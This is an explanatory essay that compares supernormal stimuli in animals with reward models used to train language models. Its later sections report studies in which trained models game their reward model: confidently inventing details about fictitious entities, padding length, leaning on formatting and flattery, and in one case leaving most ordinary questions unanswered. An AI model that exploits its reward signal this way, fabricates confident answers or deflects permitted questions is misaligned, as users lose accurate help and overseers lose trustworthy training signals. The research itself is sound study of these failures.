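Koehler and Zagarus compared the natural egg only with the black-and-white dummy. This comparison cannot show whether the preference keeps rising with contrast or peaks somewhere between the two. Ghirlanda and Enquist therefore called their explanation provisional and proposed testing the full order of preference.

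The explanation also has trouble with speckles, which differ from egg to egg and move when the bird turns an egg. A receptor that receives light from a speckle now will later receive it from the ground colour, so averaged over many eggs there is no reason for its weight to be negative. The plover must first extract something like contrast from the image before the weights can work. Ghirlanda and Enquist met a similar problem with pigeons' responses to tilted lines, which their receptors cannot account for. They suggested that cells combining several neighbouring receptors could process the input first. But then one must again choose features, which the receptor description was meant to avoid.

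*Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions* describes an experiment on cichlids that live in empty snail shells, using printed replica shells with exaggerated attributes. The most common preference was open-ended, with no peak. The most extreme replicas were three standard deviations above the average, which is rare but possible in natural shells. The fish use the shells of dead snails, so their choices cannot affect how the shells evolve. The preference therefore cannot have coevolved with the shells, as a preference for a mate's ornament can.

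### The red rod

The best-known supernormal stimulus is a long, thin red rod with three white bands near its pointed end. A newly hatched herring gull pecks at the red spot near the tip of its parent's yellow bill, and the parent regurgitates food. In 1950 Tinbergen and Perdeck reported that chicks pecked more at the rod than at a model of the parent's head.

Peck rates also provide some evidence of addition. *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (Ross-Smith, 2009) cites experiments from 1987 and 1989 in which the chicks' responses to the separate components of a model added up to their response to the complete model. If chicks add redness, thinness and contrast, a rod that is redder, thinner and higher in contrast than a bill should score higher.

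Tinbergen and Perdeck had another explanation. A chick crouching in the nest may first see its parent's bill from below, where the red area looks longer and thinner, so the rod would resemble what the chick actually sees. If so, the chick does have a template, and the experimenters had been comparing the rod with the wrong view of the bill. Ross-Smith objected that the view from below does not explain the white bands, and that chicks of black-headed, laughing and ring-billed gulls also prefer exaggerated models, though their parents have no red spot. She added that gull chicks soon walk about the nest, so they need not see the bill from below. She also found little support for the explanation in her own experiments on lesser black-backed gulls.

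Ross-Smith found more support for the idea that the preference comes from feeding. Offered different food items, chicks favoured those that were red, thin or marked with white stripes, like the rod. A thin red object may attract a chick because it looks like food. This would make the rod weaker evidence that chicks prefer extreme values, because an object far outside the range of gull bills can be well within the range of worms. She could not exclude a third possibility, that the preference is an accident of the chick's nervous system and has no use.

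In one series she added single features of the rod to a control model, and in another she removed single features from the rod. The chicks pecked at the same control model about twice as often in the second series, perhaps because most of the other models in it were so attractive. Measuring some features in one series and some in the other, then subtracting the same baseline from all of them, would therefore give the wrong weights.

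In Tinbergen's original 1948 data, chicks pecked more at a model with a black patch on the bill than at one with a red patch. He later attributed this to having shown the red model more often than any other, and he adjusted the figures without repeating the experiment. In *Tinbergen revisited*, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) tested this explanation with replicas of his models. Chicks pecked most at the red model when all models were shown equally often, but not when the red model was shown more often than the others. The order of the other models was the same in both cases.

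The chicks had lost interest in the red model because they had seen it too often. A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. If pecking drops by 10% with every showing, a model shown ten times averages 65% of its initial rate, and a model shown twice averages 95%. The first model would have to be about 46% more attractive initially to match the second model's average. Tinbergen's correction was right about the direction, but the replication concerns only the colour of a patch on a model head, so it neither supports nor undermines the claim about the rod.

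### What stops the climb

A receptor's firing rate has a maximum and cannot fall below zero, so the score of any real stimulus has an upper limit. The limit comes sooner if the animal cannot tell a strong stimulus from a stronger one. The science writer Matt Ridley describes work by Mike Ryan on the túngara frog, whose males add extra notes to their calls. A female can tell a simple call from an elaborate one but not an elaborate call from a very elaborate one, much as people can tell five oranges from six but not 100 from 101. Frog-eating bats home in on the same calls, but in Ryan's experiments the bats did not explain the limit. In the silver-washed fritillary, males respond more strongly when an experimenter speeds up the flashing of the female's wings beyond its natural rate. This response must also stop increasing by the time the flashes are fast enough for the male's eye to blend them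 together.

The response to some features levels off well before the receptors do. Ross-Smith found that bill models with a small spot drew fewer pecks than those with a medium one, but medium and large spots worked equally well. Both of these sizes occur in wild adults, so the response stopped rising within the natural range.

The same feature can also strengthen a second response, as large eggs seemed to increase fear in herring gulls. The drawbacks of the response itself act more slowly, through evolution. Ross-Smith suggests that a bill that provoked too much pecking would waste a chick's energy and distract it from the food. That would limit how closely real bills can evolve to resemble the rod, but it would not stop a newly hatched chick from pecking at a rod.

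Interactions limit exaggeration in a different way. Let two features run from 0 to 1 and let the score be

V = 2x + 2y − 3xy.

A dummy with either feature alone at its maximum scores 2, but a dummy with both at their maximum scores 1, so exaggerating everything works less well than exaggerating a single feature. The best values still lie at the ends of each feature's range. With y held constant, the slope for x is 2 − 3y, which does not depend on x and is positive when y is small and negative when y is large. This kind of interaction changes which extreme is best without creating a peak in between.

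If a response strictly requires both cues, as researchers proposed for the two odours in male mice, exaggerating one cue alone does not strengthen it. Configurational features can also have a true peak. The cichlid's eye-bar worked best when it was parallel to the forehead, so turning it in either direction moves it away from the best angle. Exaggeration therefore has to act on the bar's other properties, such as its blackness or length.

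## Weighted features in learned reward models

A reward model is a neural network that gives a text a single score, meant to predict how much people would like it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers score a language model's answers with a reward model and adjust the language model to write more answers like the ones that scored well. In most reward models, the last step is a weighted sum, as in Seitz's rule. Training pushes the language model towards whatever raises that sum, much as an ethologist keeps changing a dummy to get a stronger response.

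### From pairs of answers to a score

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, the activations, for every token. In an ordinary language model, the output layer turns the final activations into a probability for each possible next token. To build a reward model, developers replace this output layer with a value head, which turns the activations at the last token into one number:

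r = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b.

Each h is one activation, each w is its weight, and b is a constant. The sum has 4,096 terms in Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, one of two openly available reward models that Nadaf (2026) analysed in *reward-lens*.

Developers train the network on pairs of answers to the same question, one of which a person (or sometimes another model) has judged better. Training adjusts the weights so that the chance of preferring answer A to answer B fits

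p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

The same formula, with an added term for the favoured side of the nest, would scale the gulls' choices between eggs. The training loss is −ln p. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher than the other, p is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, p is 12% and the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so b cancels out, and a score is meaningful only in comparison with the score of another answer to the same question.

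The score is exactly linear in the last activations, but those activations depend on the text in a highly non-linear way. They have to, because people's preferences among answers are often configurational. For example, people usually prefer a refusal when a request is harmful and a helpful answer when it is harmless. In one training pair in *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the user asks for tips on a video game move. The preferred answer gives the tips, and the other refuses because the move is unsafe.

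No fixed weights for refusing and helping can make a reward model prefer refusal when a request is harmful and help when it is harmless, just as no fixed weights for a bar's orientation and direction of movement can produce the toad's response to it. The layers below the value head must compute something like "refuses a harmful request", which the value head can then add to other features.

Nadaf's measurements show that little can be learned about those layers from the final sum. The network has 64 main components, two in each of its 32 layers. Their outputs and the input add up to the last activations, so the score splits exactly into one contribution from each component and one from the input. Nadaf compared each component's contribution with the effect of swapping its activity between the preferred and the rejected answer.

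In one Skywork pair, a component in the last layer contributed the most, 5.6 points, but swapping a component in the first layer changed the score by 30 points, because every later layer works on the first layer's output. Across three pairs per model, the average rank correlation between contribution and effect was −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for the other model, ArmoRM. Three pairs are too few to estimate the size of the gap between contribution and effect, but its cause applies beyond these models. Recording from a toad's brain and destroying part of it can also give different impressions of which cells matter.

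### Reading the sum with sparse autoencoders

A single activation rarely means anything to a person. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the whole list of activations as a few active features out of a large set. Its encoder gives each feature a strength z, usually keeping only the strongest few and setting the rest to zero. Its decoder must then rebuild the activations from what remains:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + a constant.

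Each d is a feature's direction, a list of numbers as long as h. Putting this into the value head gives

r ≈ z₁(w·d₁) + z₂(w·d₂) + … + a constant,

where w·d is the sum of the products of the weights and the direction's entries. Each feature thus has a weight of its own, and the score becomes an itemised bill, or a "scorecard", as *IR³* (2026) puts it.

In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe SARM, a reward model whose score is exactly the sum of each feature's strength times its weight. They trained an autoencoder on the middle layer of Llama-3 language models, using about a billion tokens of web text. They then replaced the layers above it with a value head that computes this sum directly from the features. Keeping the autoencoder fixed, they trained the lower layers and the value head on 80,000 pairs of answers. The version based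 on the 8-billion-parameter Llama has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active at once.

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o describe features from the texts that activated them. The table gives some of the weights in ten-thousandths.

| Description of the feature | Weight | A text that activates it |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +8.0 | a solution that ends with its answer in a box |
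| General advice | +7.6 | a comparison of two books that wishes the reader well |
| Ethical considerations | +7.1 | an offer to answer further questions |
| Derogatory or offensive tone | −8.3 | a bar joke about nationalities |
| Harmful actions and advice | −8.8 | an advertisement for stolen card details |

The signs of the weights agree with common sense, but some features respond to simpler cues than their names suggest. For example, an offer to answer further questions activates a feature labelled as ethical considerations, which raises the score. Like the robin's tuft of red feathers, the offer is a small cue that usually accompanies what matters.

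The weights also do not show how much a feature contributes, because that depends on how strongly it is active. A feature with a weight of 0.0008 adds 0.08 points at a strength of 100 and 0.8 points at a strength of 1,000.

Using a readable sum did not reduce accuracy. The largest SARM scored 73.6 on the benchmark RewardBench 2, against 71.8 for the best conventional 8-billion-parameter model in the comparison. The lead is small, since changing the number of features in a smaller SARM moved its score by up to 1.3 points. Replacing the trained encoder with a randomly initialised layer lowered the score to 68.4, so the autoencoder's features did help.

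Zhang and colleagues then multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant. The scores of good answers to safety questions rose, while other scores, including those of bad answers to the same questions, barely changed. A weight has no effect where its feature is inactive, so the experiment showed that the feature was mostly inactive outside the good safety answers.

In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) left the language model unchanged and trained only a small network on top of it. They looked for features that were active more often in preferred answers than in rejected ones, or the reverse, and kept 128 of each kind. For each feature they calculated the overlap between the model's activations and the feature's direction, as Ghirlanda and Enquist did for patterns of receptor activity. The network takes these 256 values as input and has a hidden layer, so the features can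 interact and the score is not a plain weighted sum.

The table shows how often different versions scored the better answer higher, in per cent.

| Input to the small network | Safety | Adversarial requests | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All activations | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| Selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Strengths of the selected features | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |

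The selected directions keep nearly all the accuracy, but random directions come within three points. Information about which answer people prefer is evidently spread widely through the activations, so high accuracy is weak evidence that the named features are the ones that matter. The top features for truthfulness included false remarks and joking, which are plausible cues, and concluding statements, which have no obvious connection with truth.

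Liu and colleagues also used the reward models to filter a language model's own answers before training it further. Filtering with the selected directions gave results 0.3 to 1.2 points better than filtering with all activations. They suggest that the selected features are more stable when the answers differ from those in the training pairs.

In SAFER, Shi and colleagues analysed reward models that they had trained in the ordinary way on about 102,000 pairs, mostly about safety. They ranked their autoencoder's 16,384 features by how much each one's activity differed between preferred and rejected answers, asked GPT-4o to rate the top ones for relevance to safety, and kept 32. In a separate check on 500 features, GPT-4o and human raters gave the same rating more than 80% of the time.

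Shi and colleagues tested whether a feature affects the score by multiplying its strength by five. The feature is active in refusals and in discouragement of violence and hate speech. Preferred answers to 20 safety questions gained 1.04 points on average, and those to 20 general questions gained 0.02. If the score is linear in the feature, multiplying its strength by five adds four times its original contribution, so it originally contributed about 0.26 points to the safety answers. But a quarter of the network lies between this autoencoder and the value head, so the score may not be linear in the feature. Multiplying the strength by two, three and four as well would test this.

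Shi and colleagues also used the features to sort training pairs. Removing the 4% that fitted the features worst raised the smaller model's accuracy on safety from 92.3% to 94.2%, and tampering with well-chosen pairs lowered it.

Feature names may mislead here too. The feature with the largest difference is described as representing harmful and discriminatory content, yet it was more active in the preferred answers, perhaps because it responds to answers that discuss such content in order to reject it. Nagilla, Manta and Jameson (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, found a similar problem in reasoning tasks. A set of features separated high-reward from low-reward solutions well, but largely by whether the solution was complete. Of the high-reward solutions, 99% put the answer in a box, compared with 69% of the others. The calculation feature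 in SARM also responds to boxed answers, so some of its weight may come from the same cue.

### Where the linear picture fails

A feature's weight describes its effect fully only if that effect does not depend on other features. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) presents a way to measure how far this holds for a language model's behaviour. The experimenter keeps or removes each active feature at random, records the response, and calculates the share of variation in the responses that a sum of separate effects cannot explain.

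With two features, each kept half the time, interaction accounts for none of the variation in the response if their effects add exactly. If the response occurs only when both are present, as researchers proposed for the two odours in male mice, interaction accounts for a third of the variation. If either feature alone produces the response but the two together do not, as in negative patterning, interaction accounts for all of it. The measure could also use a reward model's score as the response, which would extend the two-by-two test to thousands of features.

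An AND gate may thus look two-thirds additive, so a fairly good linear fit does not rule out a strict conjunction. The result also depends on how the autoencoder divides up the activations, just as the toad's additivity depended on the choice of length and height.

*PolySAE* (2026) adds terms for pairs and triples of features to the standard autoencoder. The standard decoder only adds directions, so it cannot represent a non-linear combination of two features while keeping the two separate. Modelling these interactions is difficult because 16,384 features form about 134 million pairs, far too many to fit and inspect one by one.

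Another kind of interaction arises when the weights change with the prompt. ArmoRM, for example, computes 19 scores and weights them according to the prompt. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) criticises reward models built on sparse autoencoders for usually applying the same weights to every text, and proposes a group of small scoring models whose mix depends on the input. A feature's weight would then vary with context, as the weight of red in the jewel fish differed between courtship and attack.

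Nadaf found directions for six concepts, such as agreement and verbosity, in Skywork's activations and added different amounts of each. The score changed linearly with the amount added. These were Nadaf's straightest lines, but they are weaker evidence of linearity than they appear, because the slope of each was between 2.8 and 3.0 times the direction's alignment with the value head's weights. The value head alone would produce this pattern if the directions were added near the last layer. Adding them in an early layer would test the rest of the network better.

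### What optimisation does to a weighted sum

Suppose a language model's answers vary in one feature, x, such as how confident they sound. In the original model's answers, x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model gives x a fixed weight of 1, so the reward keeps rising with x, and training would push x up indefinitely unless something limited it.

Developers usually subtract a penalty for departing from the original model. It equals a strength, b, times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For two bell curves with standard deviation 1 and means m apart, the KL divergence is m²/2. Training therefore tries to maximise

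m − b·m²/2.

The slope of this expression is 1 − bm, which is zero at

m = 1/b.

The best possible policy shifts the bell curve without changing its shape. The general solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/b) and rescales. Here r = x, so the new distribution is proportional to e^(−x²/2) · e^(x/b), which is proportional to e^(−(x − 1/b)²/2), a bell curve of the same width centred on 1/b.

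The next table adds a hypothetical true quality, x − 0.1x², to show what happens if people like more confidence only up to a point. The last two columns give the average change from the original model.

| Penalty strength b | Shift of the feature | KL divergence | Gain in score | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 12.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 50 | 10 | 0 |
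| 0.05 | 20 | 200 | 20 | −20 |

At b = 0.1, the score is twice what it was at b = 0.2 but all the improvement has gone, which is over-optimisation. The original model would produce an answer with x of 10 or more about once in 10²³ attempts, so the people who judged the training pairs would never have seen one. These values of b cannot be compared directly with those from real training runs, because b depends on the scale of the scores and on how developers count the divergence over a long text.

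With many independent features, each shifts by its weight divided by b. A feature with no weight shifts only if it is correlated with one that has weight. For example, if length has no weight but has a correlation of 0.5 with confidence, it shifts half as much as confidence does.

Removing one bias can also make another worse. Suppose two features each have a weight of 1 and developers stop training at a fixed KL divergence, K. Each feature then shifts by √K. If they set the first weight to zero, the second feature shifts by √(2K), 41% more. If b were fixed instead, the second feature's shift would not change. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) is about this kind of displacement. It cites work by Beigi and colleagues in which a language model that learned to exploit either length or flattery also increased the other.

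Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the original model and keeps the highest-scoring one. With n = 256, its KL divergence is at most about 4.5, which by the formula above limits the shift to about 3 standard deviations. For comparison, the highest of 256 draws from a bell curve averages about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean. Best-of-n sampling therefore stays close to what the model already writes, while reinforcement learning can move further away.

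### How much of the gain is real

Gao and colleagues described over-optimisation in 2023, when language models were much weaker. By 2024 others had shown that training lengthens answers and that language models flatter their users. The question for current models is how much these effects matter and which features produce them.

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) measured this with small Qwen and Llama models. They trained each language model against a Qwen and a Llama reward model of equal accuracy, then used the average score from two larger reward models as a stand-in for the true quality of the answers. For each run, they calculated the share of the gain in score that was not matched by a gain in quality. If the score rose by 2 standard deviations and quality by 1.2, the share would be 40%.

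The figures for length and formatting in the table are shares of the unmatched gain. They overlap, and the length figure is based on a correlation.

| Language model | Reward model | Unmatched share of gain | Linked to length | Due to formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 22% | 35% |
| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 14% | 8% |
| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 30% | at most 4% |
| Llama | Llama | 66% | 22% | at most 4% |

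In the first Qwen run, the share grew from 7% early in training to 39% at the end. Quality stopped improving but did not collapse as it does in the invented example. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty. In single exploratory runs, quality fell from its peak by 0.067 standard deviations with a weak penalty of 0.001, and by at most 0.007 with penalties of 0.01 and 0.05. The direction agrees with the derivation, but one run at each strength cannot establish the size of the effect. The quality measure is also imperfect, because it counts anything the two larger reward models overrate as quality.

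The language models moved towards whatever their reward model scored highly. Wang and colleagues asked them about 300 fictitious studies, towns, companies and the like, along with ordinary factual questions. Before training, the models invented details in 83% and 95% of cases and left 10% and 21% of the ordinary questions unanswered. The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident details, and the models trained against it invented details in 97% and 100% of cases. Those trained against the Llama reward model did so in only 17% and 30%, but they left 67% and 98% of the ordinary questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer.

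Flattery, a feature with almost no weight, also supports the formula. Answers that adopted a user's wrong suggestion scored about the same as answers that did not, although their quality was much lower. Training hardly changed how often the language models adopted such suggestions.

Length has become harder to describe with a single weight. In the case with the largest length effect, answers grew from 218 to 847 tokens. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a finding that an uncorrected reward model's score stops rising with length beyond about 100 tokens, much as gull chicks pecked no more at a large spot than at a medium one. Both findings could be right if the longer answers scored higher because of other things that take up space, such as lists of resources. Longer answers can also be better, so a correct reward model need not ignore length.

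Developers have reduced some of these biases. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports a reward model whose average score for mathematical solutions hardly changes with their length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested a correction on reward models that their developers had already trained to have no length bias. The correction changed the scores of short answers by less than 10%, and in one model it changed the scores of long answers by up to 20%. *SteerRM* (2026) finds the features that respond to formatting and suppresses them when the model scores a text, without new training. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) applies a similar remedy to features that change when someone rewords an answer without changing its meaning.

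Nadaf's small tests suggest that the remaining biases differ in direction between models. Skywork scored heavily formatted answers lower, and ArmoRM scored them higher. The formatting test used only two pairs of answers, so these results show at most the direction of each model's bias.

### Comparison with the animals

The table sets the reward models beside the animals that ethologists tested.

| | Animals | Reward models |
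|---|---|---|
| Where the features come from | senses and nerve cells that evolved, and experience | training on text, then on pairs of answers |
| How many there are | two effective markings in Leong's cichlids, four kinds of feature in the gulls' eggs | 65,536 in the largest SARM, at most 192 active at once |
| Who searches for extremes | an experimenter with a set of dummies | a training algorithm that changes the language model |
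| What limits the extremes | the range of the receptors, fear, the cost of the response | the KL penalty, the length of training, what a text can contain |

The searches differ in scale: the Groningen group ran nearly 1,000 trials with gulls, while one of Wang and colleagues' training runs scored about 307,000 answers (600 steps, with 64 questions per step and 8 answers per question). The training algorithm can also exploit anything that affects the score, including combinations of features that have no name, whereas a person designing a dummy varies features that people can see and name.

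The analogy fails on additivity. Experiments found that the effects of the cichlid's eye-bar and orange patch add, whereas engineers built the sum into a reward model's value head. That sum doesn't show whether the effects of two visible properties of a text, such as politeness and length, add. To find out, one would have to vary both properties in the text, as Leong varied the markings on the dummies. An engineer can, however, read and change every weight in a reward model, which no ethologist could do with a fish.

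Geese and reward models also differ in whether they meet untested extremes. Staddon argues that a goose can keep a useless preference for football-sized eggs because it never meets one. A reward model learns from fairly ordinary answers, but the training that follows produces extreme answers it has never scored. Developers can collect new judgements on those answers and train the reward model again, and Wang and colleagues cite work in which each further round reduced over-optimisation by less.

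A large egg can both attract and frighten a gull, but a plain reward model has no second response to oppose the first. Wang and colleagues added something comparable by checking a random sample of answers during training with the two larger reward models. They used the result in place of the ordinary score and subtracted a penalty if the ordinary score had been much too high. When they checked 20% of answers instead of 2%, with a penalty one-tenth as large, independent judges preferred the resulting answers about 4 percentage points more often.
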